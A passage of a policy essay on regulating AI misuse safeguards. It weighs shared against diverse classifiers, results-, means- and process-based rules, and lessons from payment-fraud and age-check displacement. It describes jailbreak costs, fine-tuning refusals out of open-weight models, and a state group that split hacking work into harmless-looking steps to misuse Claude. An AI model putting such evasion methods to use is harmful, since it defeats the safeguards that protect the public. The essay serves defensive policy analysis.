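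Providers with the same control can also warn one another about attacks. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed that independent copies of a program monitor themselves for flaws and attacks and notify the rest. A warning about a shared classifier would apply directly to every provider that runs it and might also speed up repairs. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that researchers who find jailbreaks currently face inconsistent reporting channels across companies.

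A regulator could also inspect a shared control more easily than dozens of different ones. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them. A common test can partly meet this need even if developers use different safeguards. The biosecurity group SecureBio regularly runs the same 542 biology prompts on models from ten developers. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that the share of harmless prompts one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57% in early November, a change that a developer's report at launch would not have shown.

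### Which attacks uniformity stops

In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) argue that the warning about monocultures is oversimplified and misleading. They repeat their earlier advice to the US Air Force, which was to combine a monoculture with automated diversity. Their report to the Air Force explains why this advice suits some of the report's three classes of attack better than others.

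Uniformity helps against attacks on badly configured machines because, in a varied network, somebody will almost certainly misconfigure at least one machine. Diversity helps against some attacks on errors in the software itself, because if each copy of a program differs at random, an attack written for one copy will probably crash another instead of taking control of it. But this protection is not certain, a crash can be serious for a military system, and the random changes don't help if the flaw is in a standard that every copy has to follow.

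Diversity makes attacks that exploit trust between machines worse. If the machines in a network trust one another, an attacker who gets into any of them can use it to reach the rest, and a varied network has more kinds of flaws that could let an attacker in. As in the weakest-provider argument, the attacker needs only one way in.

A configuration error in an AI safeguard might be a classifier set too leniently, or a route to the model that the classifier doesn't cover. A software error would be a correctly installed classifier judging a harmful request to be harmless. FAR.AI says every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack for which defences exist. This suggests that missing or poorly applied safeguards are a large part of the problem today, so a common requirement could help considerably.

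The benefit might not last. Birman and Schneider warned that attackers have little reason to try subtle methods while obvious ones work, so current attacks are a poor guide to future ones. Once every provider had correctly installed a good shared classifier, attackers would look for errors in it. Providers could train different versions of the classifier, a form of automated diversity, but a request that exploits a gap in the common definition of harm might still get past every version.

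### When a floor becomes a ceiling

Critics of minimum standards worry that companies will do only what the standard requires. Doing more costs money, and a stricter classifier usually blocks more harmless requests, which customers notice. If regulators and customers look only at whether a model passes, a company gets little in return for a stronger safeguard.

It may not matter much to an attacker who can use any model if the strongest companies let their safeguards fall to the required minimum. If breaking the least protected model now costs $58 and the standard raises the cost for every model to at least $5,000, the attacker still has to spend more than before. Weaker safeguards at those companies matter more when the best-protected models are also the most capable, because a terrorist could then get better help than any less capable model could have given. Anthropic and OpenAI built strong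 safeguards before FAR.AI published its standard, so they evidently have other reasons for building them. A common pass mark could weaken one of those reasons, since a company can't advertise better safeguards as easily when all its competitors hold the same certificate.

A company might do the minimum needed to pass a threshold like FAR.AI's, which counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on at least 54 of the 72 requests in a domain. A provider that reduced the success rate of every jailbreak from 80% to 70% would have no universal jailbreaks left, but attackers would still get answers to seven requests in ten. FAR.AI also compares average success rates, which would reveal how little had changed, but a regulator that checked only for universal jailbreaks would miss it.

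A fixed public test also gives companies a reason to tune their models to it. FAR.AI rewrote the jailbreaks it found online because it expects providers to block the exact wording of widely circulated ones. It also left details of the successful attacks out of its public report, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. Some tuning is useful, because a model that learns to resist 67 common building blocks of attacks is safer against people who use them. Tuning does harm when it raises a company's score but weakens protection against attacks outside the test.

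A company could also pass the Minimal Standard with a model that refuses every request. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that avoids this by combining the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers. The index gives more weight to refusals and covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. A legal minimum would similarly need to limit false refusals, which would also make it harder for companies to pass by setting their classifiers to block more of everything.

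FAR.AI proposes to keep raising the standard as attacks and defences change, so that it doesn't become a ceiling. As a private group, it can publish a new version whenever it likes, but a regulator that had written version 1.0 into a rule would have to amend the rule each time. The rule could refer to the latest version instead, but then FAR.AI would decide what companies have to do.

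## The case for requiring results and leaving the means open

A regulator can require every provider's safeguards to reach a certain level without choosing the safeguards. Under FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, a company passes if known jailbreaks fail against its model, whatever stopped them. Supporters hope this approach will strengthen the weakest providers, as a common control would, without giving attackers a single classifier to study.

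### Means, results and management

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a company's work at which the government intervenes. A rule can prescribe the means, such as a technology or a set of steps. It can prescribe a result and let each company decide how to achieve it. Or it can prescribe a management process, in which each company plans how it will find and reduce risks.

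A rule on AI misuse can prescribe a means, a result or a process. It prescribes a means if it requires every provider to run a particular classifier, and a result if it requires that no more than 1% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon succeed. It prescribes a process if it requires providers to work out how their models could help someone build such a weapon, decide what to do about it and keep records.

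Coglianese and Lazer's main example of a process rule comes from food safety. American meat inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, which is a poor way to find bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture issued rules that make each meat or poultry processor map its production, find the points where it can control a hazard and set a limit for each. The company also decides how to check these limits and what to do when it exceeds one. It doesn't need advance approval for its plan, but inspectors can read the plan and the records and take samples.

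Coglianese and Lazer argue that process rules work best when companies differ widely and the regulator has trouble measuring results. If companies are similar, one technology may suit them all, and if results are easy to measure, the regulator can require them directly.

In practice, rules that require results overlap with rules that prescribe means. A required result can be so narrow that only one technology achieves it. The US Office of Management and Budget considers it misleading to call such a rule a performance standard, according to *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* in The Regulatory Review. A limit on attack success rates would in effect mandate a particular classifier if no other classifier on the market could meet it.

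### What providers can do with the choice

A provider that chooses its own control can pick a different one from its competitors and replace it when it is defeated, without waiting for the law to change. A bypass may then work on fewer targets and for less time.

Requiring results also gives providers a stronger reason to act when a control stops working. A company that runs a prescribed classifier complies with the law even after a way to bypass the classifier has spread online. If the law requires a result, the same company is in breach until it fixes the problem.

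Officials from a dozen US agencies discussed these advantages with researchers at a workshop in 2002. The workshop report, *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002), says that rules about results let companies look for the cheapest way to comply and can accommodate new technologies and new hazards. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, considers the ability to change the means of compliance over time a key benefit of the Federal Aviation Administration's approach.

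A rule that prescribes a means can also fail to achieve its goal. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives the example of a ban on using race as a variable in AI models. A model can still learn to discriminate by using postal codes that correlate with race, and the ban may stop developers from using racial data to detect the discrimination.

A survey of experts offers some support for the idea that providers have several useful safeguards to choose from. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 measures, and at least 91% considered each measure technically feasible. Depending on the type of risk, 51% to 84% agreed that filtering inputs and outputs would be effective, and 62% to 87% agreed that outside audits before release would be. But these are opinions, and the experts assumed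 that companies would carry out the measures well. Only 7.9% of the experts worked in industry.

Some participants in the 2002 workshop thought regulators might do better to prescribe a design when the danger is great and existing technology is known to work. The danger from biological weapons is great, but AI safeguards are hardly known to work, since testers at the UK AI Security Institute broke every system they tried. A regulation that prescribed today's best classifier would also require a design that its makers expect to replace.

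The workshop produced little evidence that rules about results work better overall. Several participants thought them preferable in the vast majority of cases, but the group knew of hardly any studies comparing them with other rules. Fifteen years later, in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) warned against treating rules about results as a cure-all and urged regulators to consider how they would enforce each alternative. Companies can also meet a target in harmful ways. For example, an AI provider might reduce misuse by demanding a passport from every user and storing all their conversations for years.

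### Somebody has to measure the result

A regulator can measure a smokestack's emissions with a sensor, but Coglianese and colleagues report that regulators have to predict performance when the harm is rare and catastrophic, such as a nuclear accident. They report that this makes a required result harder to enforce. Similarly, a regulator can learn very little about whether AI providers' safeguards work from a year without an AI-assisted biological attack.

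The regulator therefore needs a substitute that it can measure, such as the attack success rate in a test. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is below 1%, testers need to see about 300 randomly chosen attempts all fail. For a limit of 0.01%, they need about 30,000. Even at 0.01%, an attacker who could make 10,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. These figures apply only to the kinds of attack that the testers sampled, and a real attacker can use others.

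Whoever chooses the test attacks has a large say in which safeguards count as good enough. A law that only forbade providers to help terrorists would leave them free to choose any safeguard, but the regulator could hardly check compliance before an attack. If the law instead set a pass mark on a fixed list of test requests, the regulator could easily check compliance, but the list would become a required control. Companies could then tune their models to pass it, as some carmakers tuned their cars to pass emissions tests.

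Who runs the test also matters. One workshop participant feared that companies predicting their own performance would fall into "legitimate self-delusion", reading their models and data in the most flattering way. If the government checks everything instead, it may end up, in another participant's words, "essentially running everything again". AI regulators face both problems, because the company knows its model best and has the most to gain from a good result.

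Coglianese and Crum doubt that uniform tests can work for general-purpose AI. A regulator can test an AI-assisted car brake like any other brake, but people use a large language model for so many things that nobody can list every harmful output in advance. This is a good objection to regulating all AI by results. It is weaker for a few well-defined harms, such as help with chemical weapons, where FAR.AI could put the same requests to four companies' models and compare the answers.

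Coglianese and Crum prefer process rules, which oblige a company to keep looking for risks that the regulator hasn't thought of. They cite studies that found less toxic pollution in US states that required companies to plan how to prevent it, and less foodborne illness after the food-safety rules. This is better evidence than anyone offers for the other types of rule applied to AI, but it comes from hazards that don't deliberately exploit gaps in a safety plan, as people attacking an AI system do. A provider could also have an excellent plan and a classifier that is easy to bypass, and a regulator that read only the plan would not notice.

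### What AI rules prescribe

As of December 2026, none of the main AI rules requires every provider to use the same classifier, evaluation or monitor. Most prescribe a process. The Chinese standard comes closest to prescribing means, but each company still builds its own version of the controls.

| Rule | Force | Type | What companies choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: the most capable general-purpose models | Binding | Mostly process | Tests and safeguards |
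| EU Code of Practice: safety and security chapter | Voluntary, but helps to show compliance with the Act | Mostly process | Risk thresholds, tests and safeguards |
| EU AI Act: marking AI-generated content | Binding | Result | Marking technique |
| EU code on marking, draft of December 2025 | Voluntary | Means | Particular product for each kind of mark |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Process | Risk thresholds, tests and safeguards |
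| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended standard, used in official safety assessments | Means and results | Keywords, test questions and classifiers |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary | Process | Nearly everything, including the auditor |

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. Providers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act calls for "standardised protocols and tools" in evaluations but names none.

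The Code of Practice describes the process in more detail. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, quotes the Code's measure on risk thresholds. Companies that sign must define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not yet reached. Each company decides where to set those levels. The Code also requires a result, though a loosely specified one, which is that safeguards withstand adversarial pressure. It gives filtering as an example of a safeguard but does not prescribe a particular filter.

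California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to write, publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined, so the safeguards it promises are binding, but only on that company. It can change them by publishing a new version and explaining why. The law comes close to what supporters of flexible rules want, since a company can replace a broken control without asking the legislature.

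METR's comparison of safety policies suggests what companies do when they can choose their own methods. Twelve companies had published policies by December 2025, before SB 53 took effect. All twelve described safeguards for models in use, nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and seven committed to tests designed to reveal a model's full capabilities.

The companies set different thresholds. Anthropic's first threshold for weapons applied to a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training. OpenAI asked whether a model gave novices meaningful help beyond that of the tools available in 2021. Microsoft put a model in its high-risk category if it meaningfully helped someone with moderate skill produce a known weapon. The same model might therefore need stronger safeguards at one company than at another. An attacker can't assume that all twelve companies have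 the same weakness, but can look for the one with the loosest threshold.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect that AI produced them. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The experts who drafted the accompanying code in December 2025 concluded that no single technique could achieve this required result. They proposed that signatories combine information attached to the file, such as a digitally signed record of its origin, with an invisible watermark in the content.

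The draft therefore prescribes layered marks. A screenshot removes the attached record, but the watermark may survive. But the requirement that marks be interoperable encourages companies to use the same formats, because a detector can only read marks it recognises. If most companies settled on one record format and one watermark, an attacker would have to defeat two controls instead of one, but could then use the same method on nearly everyone's content.

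**China's GB/T 45654-2025** is a recommended national standard, but it matters more than that status suggests because Chinese rules require many public AI services to pass a safety assessment, and the standard explains how to carry one out. A provider needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which together cover 31 kinds of risk, from political content to discrimination and breaches of privacy. Assessors put a sample of at least 1,000 of these questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

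The standard also requires two sets of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything, as it could under FAR.AI's Minimal Standard.

Companies write their own keyword lists and test questions, so a phrase missing from one list may be on another. But keyword lists still share weaknesses. Chinese internet users have long replaced forbidden words with others that sound the same, which can get past any list that doesn't include the substitutes. A rule that prescribes a kind of control can therefore cause shared failures even if every company uses a different product. The test questions are less exposed to this problem if companies don't copy them from one another.

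President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now listed as SpaceX in White House announcements) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

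Each company promised to set up internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will each check that these controls work, and an independent committee of the board will receive the reports. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the controls must also ensure that models don't hack into other systems. This is the closest the agreement comes to requiring a result, but the agreement includes no test or pass mark for it.

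*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold the board committee's first meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

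No government has yet required all AI providers to use the same control, so the case against such a requirement doesn't exactly describe any existing rule. The US order on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 led to a specific classifier at only one company. The more immediate question is whether companies will choose the same control even when they are free to choose different ones.

### How companies may converge anyway

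Choosing a safeguard costs money, and the choice may be wrong. Coglianese and colleagues note that some companies, especially small ones, would rather be told exactly what to do. Governments and trade associations often respond with nonbinding codes of practice, which usually contain the kind of detailed instructions that the results-based rule was supposed to replace. Something similar happens when the regulator must approve the method a company uses to predict its performance. The law allows other methods, but few companies will want to be the first to defend one.

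The EU's rules create this incentive openly. Until a European harmonised standard (a technical standard written at the Commission's request) is available, a provider of a general-purpose model can rely on the Code of Practice to show that it complies with the Act. Once the standard is available, the authorities presume that a provider that follows it complies with the duties it covers. A provider that follows neither must show that its own approach is adequate. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code, so this alternative is open in practice, at least to a company with many lawyers. A smaller provider would probably follow the standard, including any particular test or safeguard it recommends.

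Companies can also end up with the same control by buying from the same supplier. In the earlier example, ten controls covered 10,000 targets each, and an attacker needed 20,000 to break even, so none was worth attacking. If three of the ten companies bought the same classifier, it would cover 30,000 targets and become worth attacking. This could happen without any rule requiring it, and each company's choice might be sensible, since a specialist's classifier could well be better than anything a small company would build.

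Auditors may cause a different kind of convergence. Suppose all six signatories of the White House agreement hire the same firm, which tests their different classifiers with the same attacks. If those attacks include no conversations in Welsh, the firm will miss the weakness in every classifier that handles Welsh badly. An attacker who learned how the firm tests would know to try Welsh, although some of the classifiers might handle it well.

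The number of firms that will do this work depends partly on who qualifies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the agreement doesn't define who may carry out an audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, published methods and independent checks on the auditors' work. Desai's own firm sells AI audits and would presumably qualify, but the complaint is reasonable. The drawback is that stricter qualifications leave fewer firms to choose from, and common criteria make their audits more alike.

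Common audit products already exist. Desai describes one from AIUC, an organisation that certifies AI agents, and the AICPA, the American accountants' association. It combines an established examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. Frequent retesting should help catch safeguards that have stopped working, but it will catch only the failures that the tests are designed to find.

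A government evaluator could have the same effect as a dominant audit firm. In May 2026, according to the consultancy EY, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced voluntary agreements with several leading developers to examine their models before release. Its evaluators can compare models and may notice a weakness that several companies share. But if developers came to see the centre's approval as the main hurdle before release, they would have good reason to prepare for its particular tests.

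The six companies that signed the White House agreement have also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they accept that it may eventually make sense to turn their commitments into law. In these meetings they will probably adopt one another's best ideas, which would help those with weak safeguards. But a later law based on their shared practice could fix in place a control that they had all chosen freely.

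Regulators can leave room for alternatives by adding what Coglianese and colleagues call an equivalency clause, which lets a company depart from a prescribed method if it shows that another works as well. The harder this is to show, the less diversity the clause preserves. If showing equivalence takes a year and a million dollars, nearly everyone will use the prescribed method. A regulator can reduce that burden by accepting several methods from the start, as Britain's regulator did for websites that must check users' ages.

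## Do adversaries break the required control or go around it?

If a required control concentrates attacks, adversaries should specialize in breaking it, but they may go around it instead. Chip cards, two-factor payments and age checks on websites each became compulsory at a known time. In all three cases, most of the activity that investigators could see moved to places the control didn't reach.

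### Chip cards

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds the same data for every purchase. A thief who copies it, for instance with a reader hidden in a cash machine, can write the data onto a blank card and use it to make purchases. A chip is much harder to copy because it holds a secret key that never leaves it. For each purchase, the shop's terminal sends the chip the amount and a random number, and the chip uses the key to turn them into a code that the bank can check. Recording the code doesn't help a thief, because the next purchase needs a different one.

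Card networks made chips effectively compulsory through their contracts with banks and shops. From January 2005 in Britain and October 2015 in the United States, a shop that couldn't read chips was generally liable for fraud that a chip would have prevented.

In both countries, fraud in shops with copied cards then fell, and online fraud with stolen card numbers rose. An online customer types in the card number, so the chip plays no part. Thieves also copied the magnetic stripes that British cards still carried and used the copies in countries without chip terminals. Britain's total card losses were higher in 2008 than in 2004, then fell below the 2004 level in 2009. Online shopping was growing quickly, so online fraud would probably have risen even without chips, and the totals don't show how much of it had moved from shops.

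The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) gives more recent figures for the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Online and other remote purchases made up about 28% of card spending in 2024 but 83% of card fraud. Of every €100,000 spent remotely by card, €91 was fraudulent, compared with €7 in person. Counterfeit cards accounted for 11% of the in-person fraud, or about 2% of all card fraud.

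Giving different banks different chips would have barely changed these figures, because a thief who buys online with a stolen card number doesn't have to get past a chip.

### Two-factor payments in Europe

The EU tried to close the online gap with a rule called strong customer authentication. Since 2020 it has required banks and other payment companies to ask for two kinds of proof before most electronic payments. The proof can be something customers know, such as a password, something they have, such as a phone, or something they are, such as a fingerprint. For remote payments, the check produces a code that is valid only for one amount and one payee, so a thief who intercepts it can't use it to pay someone else.

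Complete fraud figures begin only in 2022, so they can't show what the rule changed, but they can be used to compare payments with and without authentication. Within the EEA in 2024, card payments without authentication had twice the fraud rate of those with it. Payment companies choose which payments to exempt, so the difference may not be due to authentication itself. Among bank transfers, the authenticated ones had more fraud. The EBA and ECB explain that exempt transfers include many that are of little use to fraudsters, such as those between a customer's own accounts.

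The strongest sign of displacement is that card payments to recipients outside the EEA, where the rule may not apply, had 17 times the fraud rate of domestic ones. Part of this difference looks like regulatory arbitrage, since a fraudster with a stolen card number can pick a shop in a country that doesn't require authentication. The missing rule can't explain all of it, though. Outside the EEA, unauthenticated card payments had three times the fraud rate of authenticated ones, so the authenticated ones still had at least a third of the overall foreign rate, or more than five times the domestic rate. Weak cooperation between payment companies in different countries may account for some of the rest.

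Fraudsters can also look for payments that the rule exempts. The EBA and ECB suspect that they do, because most kinds of exempt remote card payment had a higher fraud rate than the 0.033% average for all card payments. The average for remote card payments, 0.091%, is a fairer comparison. Recurring payments were above it, at 0.13% to 0.14%. Companies exempted other payments because they judged the risk to be low, but these had a fraud rate of 0.08% to 0.09%, about the same as the average. Small contactless payments, the most common exemption in shops, had a fraud rate that rounds to zero. A thief needs the card itself to make one, and can't spend much at a time.

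Fraudsters have increasingly avoided the control by persuading customers to pay them. For example, a caller who claims to be from the bank's fraud department tells the customer to move money to a "safe" account. The customer enters their password, approves the payment on their phone and sends the money to the payee shown on the screen. Such manipulation accounted for 65% of the value of fraudulent bank transfers in 2023 and 74% in 2024.

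The total value of fraudulent transfers rose by 24% over the same year, to €2.5 billion. Fraud by manipulation therefore grew from about €1.3 billion to about €1.9 billion, while other transfer fraud fell from roughly €710 million to €650 million. If fraudsters had only switched methods, the two changes would have been about the same size. Most of the growth in manipulation must have had another source, perhaps new criminals or existing ones who became better at it.

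These scams show the limits of using diverse controls. Banks already use different combinations of passwords, phones and fingerprints, but a customer who believes the caller will complete whichever check the bank requires. Since October 2025, the EU has also required most payment companies in the euro area to check whether the payee's name matches the account and tell the customer the result before sending the money. This may make some victims reconsider, but a skilled scammer will have an explanation for a mismatch.

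### Age checks in Britain

Britain's Online Safety Act comes closer to a test of diversity, because Ofcom, the communications regulator, accepted several controls from the start. Since 25 July 2025, websites that allow pornography have had to use "highly effective" age checks to keep children from seeing it. Ofcom lists seven methods that can meet this standard. A website can estimate a visitor's age from a photograph of their face or the use of their email address, compare their face with an identity document, or check with a bank, credit card company, mobile network or digital identity service.

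Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) distinguishes between bypassing a check, such as by moving to a website without one, and circumventing it, such as by using a false identity document. Bypassing corresponds closely to displacement, and circumventing to specialization.

Ofcom found many signs that people moved from pornography websites with age checks to ones without them. It used traffic estimates for 58 websites, some that had used checks since July 2025 and some that had never introduced them. Daily visitors fell sharply at the websites with checks. Average daily visitors stayed about the same at the 17 websites without checks, but 10 of them gained visitors, and one went from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000. In June 2026, 64 of the country's 100 most popular pornography websites had checks, ten blocked British visitors, and the other 26 were open to anyone. The number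 of websites in the top 100 with checks had been falling since January as unchecked websites became more popular.

Ofcom also monitored the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14 for 28 days each. About 8% visited a pornography website, and half of those children opened only websites with age checks. The other half, 4% of the group, reached websites that would show them pornography. Most visits lasted less than ten seconds, which suggests children were trying one website after another. A 14-year-old boy who had visited only Pornhub in an earlier round of the study visited 25 pornography websites in the later one. In May 2026, a third of the results on the first page of a Google search for pornography led to websites with neither an age check nor a block on British visitors.

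Some users went around the checks without changing websites. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through a computer elsewhere, so someone in Leeds can appear to be in Norway. Many websites check the ages only of visitors who appear to be in Britain. The number of people using VPN apps each day rose from 1.2 million before the checks to 2.2 million afterwards. Ofcom can't tell how many of the new users were children, since adults also have reasons to avoid sending their passport to a pornography website.

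Ofcom has much less evidence that people defeated the checks directly. It received reports of fake driving licences and of users who fooled the face checks on Reddit and Discord with pictures of a video game character. The Age Verification Providers Association, which represents companies that sell the checks, said such tricks usually work only where a website has weakened or switched off a safeguard. The association has an interest in saying so, but Ofcom did find websites that did not test whether a live person was in front of the camera.

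The table gives a rough comparison using figures from BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey of 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 carried out for the government in May 2026. The last four rows are estimates, calculated by multiplying the 24% of children who had pretended to be someone else by the share of them who named each method.

| What children had done | Share of all children | Response |
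|---|---|---|
| Chosen a website, app or game because it had no age check | 37% | Went around |
| Chosen one because its check was easy to pass | 34% | Found a weaker check |
| Used a tool that changed their apparent location | 10% | Went around |
| Given a false date of birth | about 11% | Defeated the check |
| Used a parent's or relative's identity details | about 3% | Defeated the check |
| Used someone else's identity details | about 1% | Defeated the check |
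| Altered an image or disguised themselves | about 1% | Defeated the check |

A false date of birth defeats only checks that Ofcom does not accept. Among methods that could work against a stronger check, changing location was about twice as common as all the others combined. However, many children declined to say exactly what they had done, and the survey covered games and messaging apps as well as pornography. Most of the children who looked for services without checks wanted something other than adult content.

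Displacement is also easier to detect than specialization. Traffic figures change when visitors leave for another website, but if a child passes a face check with a picture of an adult, the website records one more adult. Surveys can detect this only if children admit to it. Ofcom reports that 5% of children aged 13 to 17 had got around a strong check in the past year, but warns that this figure may be too low.

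Accepting seven methods also produced less diversity than the number suggests. Face estimation accounted for 68% of completed checks on the 19 pornography websites Ofcom examined, so a reliable way to fool it would have worked in many places. Most websites also let visitors choose from several methods, which helps adults who have no passport or credit card but also lets a child pick the weakest. If three methods each wrongly admit 5% of children, and their errors are independent, a child who can try all three has about a 14% chance of getting in. Diversity is more useful between websites than within one, because an attacker has to start again at each website that uses a different control.

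### When diversity matters

An attacker who meets a control can break it, go around it or give up. Suppose misusing a protected system is worth $100 to an attacker. Breaking a control that every provider shares costs $80 per target, because the attacker can spread the work over many targets, but breaking a control that only one provider uses costs $200. An unprotected alternative is worth $60 and costs $20 to find and use. If the regulator extends the rule to most alternatives, the cost of finding and using one that is still unprotected rises to $70.

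| Controls | Alternatives | Profit from breaking | Profit from going around | Attacker's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Open | $20 | $40 | Go around |
| Different | Open | −$100 | $40 | Go around |
| Shared | Mostly closed | $20 | −$10 | Break |
| Different | Mostly closed | −$100 | −$10 | Give up |

While the alternatives are open, the attacker goes around the controls whether or not providers share one, so paying for different controls doesn't help against this attacker. Once the alternatives are mostly closed, whether the attacker breaks the control or gives up depends on whether providers use different controls. A regulator that closes the alternatives may therefore cause the specialization that critics of a shared control fear.

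The payment and age-check cases all belong in the upper half of this table. Fraudsters could turn to online shops, foreign merchants and gullible customers, and children could turn to thousands of unchecked websites. Few of them seem to have attacked the control itself, but this is weak evidence that a shared control is safe, because they had easier options.

The alternatives to breaking the control may also gradually disappear. By July 2026, Ofcom had investigated the companies behind 88 adult websites, and 73% of those websites then introduced age checks or blocked British visitors. If this continues, a trick that defeats facial age estimation will become more valuable each year, even if the technology doesn't change. Ofcom would then have more reason to encourage methods that fail in different ways.

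### Displacement and failure

A mandatory control can reduce harm even if every remaining attacker goes around it instead of trying to break it. In the example above, an attacker who would have made $100 without any control makes $40 after going around it, and attackers who would earn less than $20 from the alternative give up.

A control's benefit depends on how much of the harm it prevents reappears elsewhere. If a control prevents 100 frauds and 60 new ones occur in places it doesn't cover, there are still 40 fewer frauds. To measure this, a regulator needs figures for both the places the control covers and the places adversaries might go instead. Most of the available evidence lacks one or the other.

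In Britain, Pornhub's unique visitors fell by 31% in one month after the checks began, The Independent reported, but the drop alone doesn't show how many visitors gave up and how many went elsewhere. Ofcom therefore also looked at estimated traffic to about 21,000 adult websites, with and without checks, and found that it had fallen by about a third. If everyone had moved to an unchecked website on this list, the total would have stayed the same. The estimates overstate the fall because they miss people who connected to a VPN before they began browsing. But part of the fall is probably real, since 47% of adults in a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child-protection charity, said they were watching less pornography. Nobody has separate traffic figures for children, whom the law is meant to protect.

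Ofcom concludes that the checks work at individual websites but not yet across the industry. That seems right, because a check may well stop a younger child who comes across one, but a determined 16-year-old can find a website without one within minutes.

Displacement makes things worse if the new place is more harmful than the old one. Some respondents told Ofcom that unchecked websites may carry pirated or illegal material. In 2024, the average fraudulent card payment was €76, while the average fraudulent bank transfer was €2,155. A fraudster who switches from using stolen card numbers to deceiving people over the phone may therefore take far more from each victim. The victims are also less likely to get their money back. According to the EBA (2025), customers bore about 85% of the losses from transfer fraud, mainly because of scams that tricked them into paying, compared with 38% for card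 fraud.

The country that imposes the rule may not notice harm that moves abroad. When thieves used copies of British cards in foreign shops, the losses still appeared in British figures because British banks had issued the cards. But if a British AI provider refused to help a terrorist, who then got help from a foreign one, no comparable statistic would include the case.

### The ways around an AI safeguard

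If a government required every AI provider serving its residents to run the same misuse classifier, someone who wanted help with an attack could still look for a provider with weaker safeguards, download a model or use a service in another country.

Such a rule would have the most effect on less protected providers, because it should remove much of the hundredfold difference in cost that FAR.AI found between companies' safeguards. But the regulator may struggle to find small companies that build products on other firms' models. In Britain, about 90% of the most visited pornography websites had introduced age checks by April 2026, compared with a quarter or fewer of the least visited.

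Downloadable models are a harder problem. A developer that releases an open-weight model publishes the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone with enough computing power can run it. As with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the user can leave out the classifier. The developer may also have trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but a user can weaken or remove those refusals by training it further on examples of answering such requests. A government could require safety tests before such a model is released, or require the developer to leave dangerous material out of its training data, but it can't recall the copies that people already have.

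Services in other countries are the closest parallel to foreign card payments and unchecked websites. A user can reach a foreign provider directly, or through a VPN if it blocks visitors from the user's country. Companies can also practise regulatory arbitrage by withdrawing from a country with strict rules, as ten of Britain's 100 most popular pornography websites did, and continuing to serve everyone else without the safeguard.

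There is far less evidence about what malicious users of AI choose than about payments or pornography. The *AI Security Leaderboard* refers to cases in which lone attackers used AI models to plan shootings and bombings, terrorist groups used them in combat and daily operations, and states used them for cyberattacks. It does not report whether another model had refused these users first.

At least one capable group chose to defeat a leading company's safeguards. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in a cyber-espionage campaign. The hackers posed as security testers and split the work into steps that looked harmless individually. They could have used a downloadable model with no safeguards, so they presumably thought Claude was worth the extra trouble.

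Such reports probably make specialization look more common than it is. An AI company can see misuse of its own service, but it can't see where banned users go next, and nobody has records of people who run downloaded models on private computers. Data on British age checks have the opposite bias, because websites can detect visitors who leave but not those who cheat the check. AI companies would have to compare records of banned accounts to learn how many blocked users switch models. That would raise privacy problems and still miss anyone who had moved to a downloaded model.

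Payments may also be a poor guide to AI because a fraudster who moves from online shops to telephone scams steals money that is worth just as much, while a misuser who leaves the best-protected model may get worse help. This loss is small for someone who wants a convincing phishing email, which many models can write. For someone who needs help with a difficult step in making a weapon, it could be large enough to make breaking the safeguard a better choice than going around it.

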